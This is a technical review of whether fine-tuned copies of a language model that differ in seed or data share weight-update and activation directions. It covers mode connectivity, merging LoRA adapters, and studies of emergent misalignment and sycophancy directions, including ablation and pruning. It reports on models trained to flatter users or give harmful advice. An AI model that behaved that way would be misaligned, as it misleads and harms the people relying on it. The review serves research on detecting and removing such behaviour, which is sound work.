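Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) propose that neural networks of one design use the same few directions in their weights, whatever their task or starting values. They call this the universal weight subspace hypothesis. They analyzed more than 1,100 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, and found that a small number of directions captured most of the variation among them. Even if the hypothesis is right, it may not follow that two copies of a model fine-tuned to be sycophantic changed in the same way.

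Researchers find a joint subspace by writing each model's weights as a vector, stacking the vectors and computing the directions along which they vary most. If ten directions capture 80% of the variation among 500 adapters, ten numbers describe each adapter fairly well. This is useful for compressing adapters and shows that training does not change the weights equally in all possible directions.

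A ten-dimensional subspace doesn't identify a direction for any particular trait. It contains perpendicular and opposite directions, so two updates can lie entirely within it and still have a cosine of 0 or −1. The updates from an adapter that makes a model flatter users and one that makes it insult them could both lie in the same subspace. Testing whether two seeds produce the same direction for sycophancy requires comparing where their updates lie within the subspace.

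The most widely shared direction may also have little to do with traits. In the second stage of the personality collection, about 15% of each adapter's squared length lay along one direction that all 134 adapters shared. When the researcher added this direction to the base model, the share of replies in the first person and in character rose from 0 to 46%. Before, the model had offered advice such as "Here are a few options for the message". The direction captured a manner of speaking common to all the training transcripts.

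Some collections of adapters are spread across many directions. After the researcher subtracted the average adapter from the first-stage set, the top five directions captured about 35% of the variation, and the top 20 captured half. Leaving the average in will make the variation look more concentrated, because the average is itself a shared direction.

LoRA adapters can share a subspace because of their starting values. If all the adapters begin with the same A matrix and training changes A by only 1.5%, their input sides lie almost entirely within the same 64-dimensional subspace of the 2,560 dimensions, whatever they learned. With independent initializations, 40 adapters of rank 64 have enough rows to span all 2,560 dimensions. A low-dimensional input subspace across many independent seeds would therefore be evidence that training pulls A toward common directions. The output sides are likely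 to share some directions even without such movement, because adapters that receive similar gradients write to similar directions.

A more demanding test would use several sycophantic and several honest adapters, trained on the same questions in the same format, with a new initialization for each run. One would compute the joint subspace from adapters for other traits, fit a dividing line between the two groups within it using some of the runs, and check whether that line separates the remaining runs. If it did, the subspace would contain a sycophancy component that persists across seeds.

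## Mode connectivity and model merging

Two adapters for the same trait can be nearly perpendicular, yet engineers often average such adapters and get a model that works. Whether this is evidence that the two runs found the same thing depends on what lies between the two trained models in weight space.

### Measuring a loss barrier

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the full sets of weights of two trained models, and let L(θ) be the loss of a model with weights θ on a fixed set of examples. The loss barrier between the two is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

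L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)].

The first term is the loss of a mixture of the two models. The bracket is the loss one would expect if it changed evenly from one model to the other. The test has four steps:

1. Train two models, for example by fine-tuning one base model with two seeds.
2. Choose evenly spaced values of α and mix the two sets of weights in those proportions.
3. Measure the loss of every mixture on the same examples.
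4. Subtract the expected loss from each measurement and take the largest difference.

If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected, and researchers describe them as lying in the same basin. The cutoff for "close" is a convention. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested 30 mixtures and treated an increase in error of less than 2% as no barrier.

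Even a model with two weights, ŷ = w₂w₁x, can have a barrier. Suppose both weights are 1 in the base model and the target for x = 1 is 4. One run ends with w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 1, and the other with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 4. Both fit perfectly, but the model halfway between them has both weights at 2.5 and outputs 6.25. Its squared error is 2.25², or about 5.06, which is also the height of the barrier because the error is zero at both ends.

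The test is informative only if the path is straight. Researchers can usually find a curved low-loss path between two trained networks, so finding one reveals little about a particular pair.

### When two runs become connected

Frankle and colleagues tested how early in training the final basin is settled. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different data orders and different random image alterations. When they made the copies before any training, the error halfway between the finished models rose to the level of random guessing for all but the smallest network. This error barrier disappeared when they made the copies later, starting 3% of the way through training for ResNet-20, a small network, and 20% for ResNet-50, a larger one trained on ImageNet.

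Copies made later also have less time to drift apart. To rule out that explanation, Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks and gave every copy the full number of training steps. The results were the same.

Fine-tuning begins long after this early phase, so fine-tunes of one base model should be connected. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 more than once on the same new images, such as chest X-rays or quick drawings. They found no barrier between two fine-tunes. Networks trained on those images from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when they started from identical random weights.

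### BERT models in separate basins

Text classifiers were an exception. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, measured barriers between all pairs of the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI, whose accuracy on HANS varied widely. They also fine-tuned 100 BERT models to recognize duplicate questions (the QQP dataset) and 48 to judge whether sentences are acceptable English (CoLA). For each pair, they mixed the weights in steps of one tenth and measured the loss on 512 examples of the original task.

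They then grouped the models by the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair. Barriers were low within clusters and higher between them. Each task had a diagnostic test with inputs unlike the training data.

| Training task and test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, accuracy on HANS pairs that reuse words | 30.1% | 9.6% |
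| QQP, held-out score | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, score on questions with rearranged words | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, held-out score | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, score on sentences from new sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The smaller MNLI cluster contained 12 models, which treated a sentence as little more than a set of words. Models in the larger cluster used word order and grammar, but they tended to treat any complete phrase inside a true sentence as also true. The seed therefore determined which of two flawed strategies a model learned, and the loss on ordinary MNLI examples was enough to identify which models shared a strategy.

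MNLI is the clearest case. On QQP, the clusters differed by only 0.012 on the diagnostic test, and the held-out scores separated them better than the diagnostic scores did. On CoLA, the smaller cluster was a single model, which generalized better than the other 47. In those runs the seed apparently changed only the data order, so a new order may occasionally be enough for a fine-tune to end up in another basin. The held-out scores on MNLI also differed between clusters by half a point, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation within a cluster, though normally too small to matter when choosing between two models.

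Juneja and colleagues followed the QQP models during fine-tuning. Models near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted toward the larger one, but those near the center of the smaller cluster became more firmly settled there, so longer training would not have brought all the runs together. Reordered neurons do not seem to explain the barriers either. When neurons were matched between models, they were already in the right order, as expected of fine-tunes that share a base model.

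Two further experiments suggest modern language models may be less prone to this divergence. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but had more pretraining. Its fine-tunes did much better on HANS and formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as large as those between BERT models. In the second experiment, Juneja and colleagues trained only BERT's new final layer before fine-tuning the whole network, which greatly reduced the barriers. In the usual procedure, each run's randomly initialized final layer sends different error signals into the network from the first step, which may push runs toward different basins. A chat model fine-tuned for sycophancy keeps its existing output layer, and LoRA begins with an update of zero, so that source of divergence is absent.

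### Full fine-tunes that differ only in their seed

Models in the same basin can still have different weight updates. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) provide the best measurements of this for full fine-tuning. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, 50 times on ImageNet. The seed determined the order of the images and the random alterations to them, while the final layer always started from the same values.

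In each layer, every update had almost exactly the same length, and every pair of updates had almost exactly the same angle between them. Jang and colleagues found the same pattern with other network designs, datasets and optimizers. The angles were small for biases (the constants that a layer adds to its output) and for the final layer, and larger for the main weight matrices. They shrank steadily as training went on, so longer training made the directions of the updates more alike.

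If all updates have length ℓ and every pair has cosine c, each update is the sum of two perpendicular parts. One is the average over all seeds, which Jang and colleagues call the center, with a squared length of cℓ². The other is private to the run, with a squared length of (1 − c)ℓ², and is perpendicular to the private part of every other run. Averaging N runs leaves the center as it is and shrinks the private part to 1/√N of its length. The measured distances follow this rule closely:

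| Models averaged | Distance from the center | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.13 | 79.72% | 46.37% |
| 2 | 9.19 | 80.24% | 47.76% |
| 3 | 7.44 | 80.35% | 48.18% |
| 5 | 5.63 | 80.47% | 48.53% |
| 50 | about 0 | 80.59% | 48.85% |

Accuracy rises as averaging cancels the parts of the updates specific to each seed, so those parts seem to do slight harm. Jang and colleagues also added random noise to the center of the fine-tuned weights, scaled to match the spread of the real fine-tunes. The resulting models performed about as well as real fine-tunes at the same distance from the center. So in this setting, the seed-specific part of an update looks much more like noise than like a different solution.

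Jang and colleagues plot the angles without listing them, but an approximate overall cosine follows from another result. Their merging method averages two fine-tunes and then moves the result part of the way back toward the base model. It keeps a fraction

t = 2c / (1 + c)

of the averaged update, which gives the point closest to the center that one can reach by combining the base model and the two fine-tunes. By the same geometry, this step multiplies the squared distance from the center by t. The distance fell from 9.19 to 7.62, so t is about 0.69 and c is about 0.52, an angle of roughly 59°. The figures for three models give nearly the same cosine. It is a blend of layers whose angles differ, so it should not be read too precisely.

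The distances that Neyshabur and colleagues report allow a similar estimate. On a collection of photographs, two fine-tunes were 193 units apart, and a fine-tune was 165 units from the pretrained model. If both fine-tunes were equally far from the pretrained model, the cosine between their updates was 1 − 193²/(2 × 165²), or about 0.3. The same calculation gives values between 0.36 and 0.64 for the other three datasets.

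With millions of weights, chance would produce a cosine below 0.001, so full fine-tunes with different seeds share part of their direction. At a cosine of 0.5, half of each update's squared length is common to all seeds and half is specific to that run. The personality adapters agreed more closely, with a cosine of 0.855, when only the data order changed. The image models differ from those adapters in too many ways to identify what causes the gap between 0.5 and 0.855, but random alterations to the images probably contribute, since they give each run slightly different training data. No one seems to have measured this cosine for a language model fully fine-tuned on a trait.

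### Model soups

Engineers average models because it improves performance without adding compute at inference. *Model soups* (2022) made the practice popular. Its method is to fine-tune a base model many times, varying the seed, learning rate and other settings, and then average the weights of all the resulting models. When Jang and colleagues repeated this with 48 CLIP fine-tunes, the average scored 79.8% on ImageNet, compared with 78.4% for a single model with standard settings. On test sets with distribution shifts, it scored 52.1%, compared with 47.0%.

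A model soup might work because models trained with different settings learn different things, or because averaging removes the noise of individual runs. To separate the two explanations, Jang and colleagues mixed pairs of models from a soup and found the usual improvement. They then averaged the models from 20 seeds for each of two settings and mixed the two averages. The result was no better than either average, so most of the benefit seems to come from cancelling noise.

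*Model soups* also reports that averaging may help more when the angle between two updates is closer to 90°. This counts against treating successful merging as a sign of a shared direction, because the least aligned pairs may have benefited most from averaging.

### Averaging two perpendicular updates

Successful merging does not show that two updates share a direction, because perpendicular updates can also merge. Suppose the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) each make the model fully sycophantic on their own, and their effects add linearly. Their average is (½, ½), which has length 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and a cosine of 0.71 with each original. Each half-update contributes half the effect, so the merged model is also fully sycophantic.

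The updates D and E in the earlier two-neuron network behave this way. D adds 1 to the output for (1, 1) through the first neuron, and E adds 1 through the second. Their average adds ½ through each, so the output is still 3. This also works for updates that point partly in opposite directions. The update [−1 2; 0 0] has a cosine of −0.45 with D, but it also fits the training data, and every mixture of the two fits perfectly. Only one layer of the network changes, so the output depends linearly on the changed weights, and no barrier can arise between two solutions.

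For real networks, one can ask how large the barrier could be. Suppose that both models lie at a minimum of the loss, that their updates have length ℓ and cosine c, and that K is the greatest curvature of the loss nearby. The squared distance from either model to the midpoint is ℓ²(1 − c)/2, and the loss rises by at most K/2 times the squared distance. At the midpoint, the loss is therefore higher than at the two ends by at most

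Kℓ²(1 − c)/4.

The loss barrier between two fine-tuned models is small when the cosine similarity between their weight updates is near 1, but it is also small when the updates are short or the loss landscape is flat. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so two models can merge well even if their updates are perpendicular.

Task arithmetic also shows that merging does not require a shared direction, since it can combine a translation skill with a coding skill. One adds a task vector to the base model to give it a skill, or subtracts the vector to remove a behavior. *Efficient Model Editing with Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a merged model whose update is a weighted average of several task vectors. On each task, the merged model's loss exceeds the specialist model's by at most KC(1 + ε), where C is the largest squared length of any vector and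 ε is the largest absolute cosine between any two. This limit is lowest when the vectors are perpendicular. Vectors for unrelated tasks tend to be nearly perpendicular, and people merge them because they interfere so little.

Linearity is only an approximation. In the two-weight model, the updates (3, 0) and (0, 3) are perpendicular and each raises the output from 1 to 4, but their average raises it to 6.25, overshooting the intended change by 75%. If the target were 1.21 instead of 4, the updates would be (0.21, 0) and (0, 0.21), and their average would give 1.105² ≈ 1.221, an overshoot of 5%. The error comes from the product of the changes in the two layers, which is negligible when both changes are small. Such products matter more with large updates, high learning rates and long training. Zeng and colleagues point out that earlier experiments found that ordinary fine-tuning generalizes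 differently from a version in which the model's output changes exactly linearly with the weights.

### Merging LoRA adapters

Averaging LoRA adapters adds another source of nonlinearity, because each adapter is a product BA. In *Come Together, But Not Right Now*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two adapters on the same commonsense questions with different seeds. Ordinary adapters scored around 80%, but an equal mixture of two scored only 39%. By contrast, Nikolich and colleagues found no barrier between reasoning adapters they trained with two different seeds.

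The likely explanation is that the two groups averaged different things. Nikolich and colleagues mixed the updates themselves, which gives ½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂. Zhuang and colleagues mixed the adapter parameters, which means averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately:

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

Averaging two adapters' A and B matrices separately, then multiplying the averages, gives a product that contains only a quarter of each adapter's own update. The other two terms in the product combine a B matrix with an A matrix it wasn't trained with. If the two A matrices are independent, those terms contribute little on average, so the merged adapter produces about half the intended effect. Merging can fail even when both adapters encode the same update. Reversing the sign of every entry in both A and B leaves BA unchanged, but averaging the original matrices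 with the reversed ones gives zero.

Zhuang and colleagues also merged adapters for different language tasks in both ways. With Llama-2-7B, averaging the matrices separately gave a mean score of 47.2%, while averaging the products gave 56.8%. With the larger Llama-2-13B, the scores were 49.9% and 69.4%. A report that adapters from two seeds do not merge is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which averaging method the researchers used.

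Their own remedy is to switch off the adapters in randomly chosen layers during the first three quarters of training, fewer as training goes on, so that no layer depends too heavily on the others. Adapters trained this way kept 79% accuracy at the midpoint between them, even with the matrices averaged separately.

SeedLoRA is Liu and colleagues' method for combining adapters from different seeds. It first identifies and preserves what is strong and consistent across the adapters, then combines what is particular to each in a common subspace. In tests on mathematical reasoning, code generation and general instruction-following, the merged adapter outperformed single adapters and existing merging methods, and it matched or exceeded full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the adapters' complementary strengths.

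Noise could account for some of this. In the previous section's simple model of LoRA, a rank-64 adapter's stray response to an unrelated input is about 0.125 times its trained response. Averaging two adapters keeps the trained response and reduces the stray response to about 0.09 times the trained one. The merged adapter would then be better than either original even if both had learned the same thing. One could distinguish the two explanations by sampling each adapter's answers many times and checking whether one adapter reliably solves some problems that the other reliably fails.

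*Seeded LoRA* (Salamanca, Üstün and colleagues, 2024) avoids differences between starting points by training a general-purpose adapter first and starting every specialized adapter from it. The "seed" in the name is this trained adapter, not a random number. The specialized adapters stay linearly connected, so one can combine them with equal weights and no further training. Across 16 tasks, the combination scored seven percentage points higher on average than ordinary LoRA and a related method that chooses among several adapters.

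Adapters that start from nearly the same weights stay close only if training does not move them far. In an experiment on recognizing textures in images, Zhuang and colleagues trained pairs of adapters from either almost identical or independent starting weights. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the finished adapters were 0.05 units apart when their starts were almost identical and 1.70 when they were independent. At a learning rate 20 times higher, these distances rose to 1.71 and 3.12. If two sycophancy adapters with a common start merge well, the reason may be that start more than anything they learned about flattery.

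### Connected models can still differ

A barrier test compares losses on a set of examples, so it cannot detect differences that don't affect the loss on those examples. Updates D and F have no barrier between them on the training data, but their outputs differ for a firm user who does not sound proud, and the averaged model's output matches neither.

The BERT models in the larger MNLI cluster also shared a basin and a general strategy, but they applied that strategy to very different degrees. Their accuracy on the HANS pairs had a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. In Neyshabur and colleagues' experiments with chest X-rays, the features of two connected fine-tunes had a similarity of 0.82 in the early layers but only 0.16 in the last block of layers. A similarity of 1 means the features match up to rotation and scale.

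A barrier doesn't prove that two models behave differently, either. In the two-weight model, the solutions (4, 1) and (1, 4) both compute 4x for every input, yet the barrier between them is 5.06. Connectivity shows that two solutions can be mixed without losing performance on the examples tested, not that their updates are parallel or that they respond similarly to new inputs.

Subtraction has the same limits as averaging. If effects add linearly, subtracting one sycophantic copy's weight update from another copy trained with a different seed can remove the sycophancy, even when the two updates are perpendicular. In the small network, adding E and subtracting D returns the output for (1, 1) to its original value of 2. Adding F and subtracting D does too, but it also lowers the output for (1, 0) from the base model's 1 to 0. Similarly, the sycophantic model would look repaired on prompts like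 the training data but would be less agreeable than the base model on others.

So for two sycophantic copies, it makes sense to compute the cosine between their updates directly and to use merging to check whether the copies are compatible. One can average the updates, not the LoRA factors, and test the merged model on prompts that separate agreement from praise, such as the one from the poet who thinks her own poem is terrible. If both copies praise the poem and the merged model does too, the copies are compatible on that prompt.

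## Activation changes compared across fine-tunes

People steer and monitor models through their activations, so for these uses it matters more whether two sycophantic copies shift the residual stream in the same direction than whether their weight updates are parallel. Nearly all published comparisons concern emergent misalignment, and most vary the training data instead of the seed, so any conclusion about two sycophantic copies is an extrapolation.

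### Why activations could agree when weights do not

The later layers are nearly the same in all fine-tunes of one base model. Those layers turn some directions in the residual stream into flattery or hostility and barely respond to others. To change behavior, an update therefore has to write to directions that the later layers already respond to. If few directions have the right effect, training should find the same ones with every seed, even when the weight updates are nearly perpendicular.

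This is only a hypothesis, but the first step of LoRA training shows how it could work. Take a matrix that writes to the residual stream. For each training token t, let xₜ be the matrix's input and gₜ the gradient of the loss at its output, so that the full gradient is G = Σₜ gₜxₜᵀ. The first LoRA step is −ηs²GAᵀA, and it changes the output for a new input x by

δ(x) = −ηs² Σₜ gₜ (Axₜ · Ax).

The seed determines A, which affects only the numbers Axₜ · Ax. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, so each one is close to xₜ · x, apart from a constant factor. The typical error is 1/√r times the product of the two vectors' lengths, or 18% of that product at rank 32. The vectors gₜ depend on the data and the base model's later layers, so they are the same under every seed, but a new seed changes how much each one contributes to the update.

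For example, suppose full fine-tuning would mix two perpendicular gradients of equal length in equal proportions. If one seed mixes them in the proportions 1.18 and 0.82 and another reverses those proportions, the two activation shifts have a cosine of 0.94. For a matrix with 5,120 inputs, the weight updates would have a cosine of about 32/5,120, or 0.006.

The calculation covers one step in one matrix, but it suggests that seeds should agree less on prompts unlike the training data, because the random error can exceed xₜ · x when x is nearly perpendicular to the training inputs. However, questions on other subjects may be more like the training data than they seem. Zhang and colleagues found that the activation shifts on their financial training prompts overlapped with the shifts on their test questions.

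Two runs that share later layers can still shift activations in different directions. In the small two-neuron network, D and E shifted the hidden neurons in perpendicular directions but gave the same output. If two seeds do produce the same direction, it could be because both runs saw the same text. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires comparing runs that differ only in their seed, as well as runs that learned similar behavior from different data.

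### The same data with different seeds

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) provide the most direct evidence on seeds. They used five seeds to train rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, and a judge model rated the answers. For each model that produced enough misaligned answers, they computed a misalignment direction by subtracting the mean activation over aligned answers from the mean over misaligned answers.

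Between seeds, these directions had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 (angles of 33° to 41°). Little of this difference comes from which answers were used, because directions computed from two halves of one model's answers agreed with a reliability of about 0.98. Changing the seed therefore rotates the direction, but by much less than the nearly 90° angles typical of LoRA weight updates.

In the chat version of the model, the fifth seed produced misaligned answers only 0.12% of the time, the same rate as a control trained on secure code. Yet its activations moved 6.6 units along the misalignment direction, compared with 2.0 for the control and an average of 7.9 across all five seeds. So two copies of a model can shift by similar amounts along a direction and still behave differently. The range of 0.75 to 0.84 excludes this run because it gave too few misaligned answers to compute a direction from.

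Fine-tuning may often produce a behavior with some seeds but not others. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with multiple seeds and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. Computing directions only for the runs that became misaligned could overstate how well seeds agree.

Comparing the total activation shift is riskier than comparing misalignment directions, because most of the shift may be unrelated to the trait. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's runs, the cosine between the total shift and the misalignment direction was only 0.11. Much more of the shift pointed from the chat model back toward the pretrained model, probably because they trained on plain text without the usual chat format. The insecure-code model's shift had a cosine of −0.750 with the pretrained-to-chat direction, and the secure-code model's had −0.775. This shared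 component alone would give the two shifts a cosine of 0.750 × 0.775 = 0.58, even if the rest of each shift had nothing in common. Two sycophantic copies could look similar for the same reason, so this comparison also needs an honest copy as a baseline.

A preliminary check with sparse autoencoders also found substantial agreement between seeds. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into many features, each with its own direction. A researcher who had studied models trained on bad medical advice repeated the fine-tuning of a Llama model and a Qwen model with three seeds each, then listed the 200 features that changed most in each run.

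| Measure | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Features on all three lists of 200 | 145 | 158 |
| Misalignment features found in all three runs, out of 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Misalignment features found in at least two runs, out of 10 | 10 | 9 |

A cutoff at 200 is arbitrary, so the researcher also checked how many of one seed's top 100 features appeared in another seed's top 200, and found that 93% to 100% did. Much of this overlap could come from the medical subject or the style of the answers. The ten features the researcher had already linked to misalignment are more informative, and in Qwen only half of them appeared in every run.

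Comparing activation changes across fine-tunes requires using the same autoencoder for every run. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines autoencoders trained with 96 different seeds. The less stable features rarely reappeared from one autoencoder to another, although the subspaces they spanned did. A team that trained a new autoencoder for each sycophantic copy of a model could therefore mistake differences between the autoencoders for differences between the copies.

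### One direction across several data sets

The best-known evidence for a common direction comes from models trained on different data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on several kinds of harmful advice. They took one of the resulting models, which had a rank-1 adapter, and computed the difference between its mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then removed this direction while the model was answering questions. If v is the direction scaled to length 1, removing it means replacing each activation h with

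h − (h · v)v,

which leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), removing the layer-24 direction at every layer reduced one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it only at layer 24 reduced them to 4%. Removing the same direction from two other fine-tunes eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. When Soligo and colleagues computed a separate direction from each model, the cosines between these directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers.

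These fine-tunes started from the same chat model but differed in training data and adapter rank. If two runs produce similar activation changes despite having different data and different random A matrices, a new A matrix alone would probably not have made them differ. However, teams often leave the seed at its default value, in which case adapters of the same rank may also share their starting A matrices. Similarity across data sets is therefore only indirect evidence of similarity across seeds.

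The direction that the rank-1 adapter wrote to the residual stream was nearly perpendicular to the misalignment direction, with a cosine of 0.04 (random directions in 5,120 dimensions would typically give 0.014). Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's output reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%. The adapter apparently wrote a different direction, which later layers converted into the misalignment direction. Two fine-tunes could therefore write different directions at one layer and still produce similar ones in later layers.

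Nadaf compared three published models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. After removing a component common to all three, Nadaf measured how far their activation shifts pointed the same way. The models scored 0.90 on this index, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. But random adapters have not learned from any text, so this comparison doesn't measure how much of the agreement would also appear after harmless training. Nadaf also trained a model on a mixture of harmless data from four subjects. This raised the log probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 115 nats, nearly as much as the 128 nats from a harmful mixture of the same size. However, the model trained on the harmless mixture gave misaligned answers 1.0% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the harmful one. Much of what fine-tuned models have in common may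 therefore have little to do with their misbehavior.

### Data sets that give different directions

Harmful advice about medicine, finance and sports has a similar conversational format, which may explain much of the agreement. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* by adding data in other formats. They trained some models on insecure code and others on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical advice as code while keeping its content.

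The first three rows of the table are from Drake and Eberstadt, and the rest are Li and colleagues' results, averaged over layers.

| Base model | What differed between the fine-tunes | Cosine between misalignment directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Seed only | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Insecure code and medical advice | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Five other pairs of data sets | 0.03 to 0.12 |
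| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice as conversation and as code | 0.46 |

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they measured similarity. When comparing models trained on different data sets, Drake and Eberstadt first whitened the activations, rescaling them so that directions that vary a lot across all text count for less. Whitening reduced the cosine between their financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. These models also differed in training method, since the code model used LoRA and the others used full fine-tuning.

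Even so, both studies found that a direction from one data set can fail on another. In Li and colleagues' study, an Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. The study did not test a random direction for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether that increase is specific to the code direction. Drake and Eberstadt, who did test one, found that removing their medical model's own direction reduced misalignment from about 21% to 10%, while removing either a random direction or the insecure-code direction did not reduce it.

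*There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, an informal post, reports that models trained on profanity form a separate cluster from other misaligned models. Most of its data sets were used for only one training run, and a commenter objected that runs differing only in their seed can vary significantly. The author replied that two medical models uploaded by different groups had yielded nearly identical directions. This suggests that separate runs can produce nearly the same direction, although the two groups may have used the same seed and settings.

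These results weaken the idea that only a few directions can produce a given behavior. The later layers seem to respond to several, and the training data influence which of them fine-tuning uses. Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on the base model's activations. They measured how far each test prompt's activation was from the average activation of the training prompts. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer test prompts, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data.

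Those distances depend only on the base model and the data, so they are the same for every seed. If they determine which prompts fine-tuning affects, runs with different seeds should affect much the same prompts, but runs on differently formatted data might not. For sycophancy, switching the training data from conversational answers to code reviews could matter more than changing the seed.

### Shared attention heads and weights

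Two models can have similar activation directions but use different components to produce them. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* looks for common components in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. All three had rank-32 adapters and nearly the same training settings. The search had four steps:

1. Compute a misalignment direction for each fine-tune from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers.
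2. Run the same prompt through the base model and the fine-tune.
3. Replace one attention head's output in the base model with the fine-tune's, and measure how far this turns the layer-23 activation toward the misalignment direction.
4. Repeat for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and rank them.

Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If each top five were chosen independently at random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.001. But some heads might rank highly after any fine-tuning because they carry a lot of information to the last token or sit just before layer 23.

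A second experiment tested whether the selected heads affect behavior. While each fine-tune was answering, the outputs of its five top-ranked heads were replaced with those of the same heads in the base model, run on the same text. The controls used ten random sets of heads from the same layers instead.

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Five selected heads restored | Random heads restored |
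|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The effect was clear for the finance and sports models. For the medical model, the advantage over random heads was 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2. The experiment used only nine test prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the results might differ with other prompts.

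The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between fine-tunes. The paper measures how strongly each fine-tune prefers a misaligned answer to an aligned one, first with its own head outputs, then with the base model's, and then with another fine-tune's. Switching to the base model's outputs weakened this preference, and using another fine-tune's outputs restored between 0.59 and 1.19 times the lost amount. The lowest value came from putting the medical model's outputs into the finance model, and the highest from putting the sports model's outputs into the medical model. The test used the same nine prompts and answers written by the medical model, which may not represent the other two models well.

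The experiment had only one run per data set, so it did not test how the seed affects which heads the model relies on. But the three runs used different data, which is usually a larger change than a different seed. If they still rely on the same heads, two runs with the same data and different seeds probably do too.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues looked for shared components among individual weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), they scored each weight w by

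w × ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss on a misaligned model's answers. To first order, setting w to zero changes the loss by minus this score. A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight that helps the model produce those answers. They set such weights to zero unless they were also important for ordinary tasks, then fine-tuned the pruned model on harmful advice.

Pruning reduced emergent misalignment, but the pruned models still learned the harmful advice in their training data. In most cases, pruning weights identified with one subject also reduced the misalignment from fine-tuning on another. Random pruning did not have this effect. Since Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights before fine-tuning, the later runs must have depended on something the base model already contained. Every seed starts from the same base model weights, so different seeds should share this dependence, though the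 experiment does not show whether their activations would shift in the same direction.

### Structure that exists before fine-tuning

If training uses directions that the base model already has, it should be possible to find them before fine-tuning. Nadaf did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf had the model generate a response under a neutral system prompt, then process that same response twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. Because the words were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker.

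For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four strongest directions of this difference. The subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.513, measured as the mean squared cosine of the principal angles, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. An overlap of 0.513 corresponds to typical angles of about 45°, so the subspaces shared much of their structure but were not identical.

Nadaf then removed the subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. Averaged over three seeds, 0.0% of answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. When a random subspace with the same number of dimensions was removed instead, 27.5% were misaligned. Adding the original subspace to the model without any fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

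However, removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the harmful behavior in the training data, so the model may have lost the ability to play any reckless character. Removing the subspace from an already fine-tuned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The model therefore seems to need these directions to learn the behavior but can express it partly through others.

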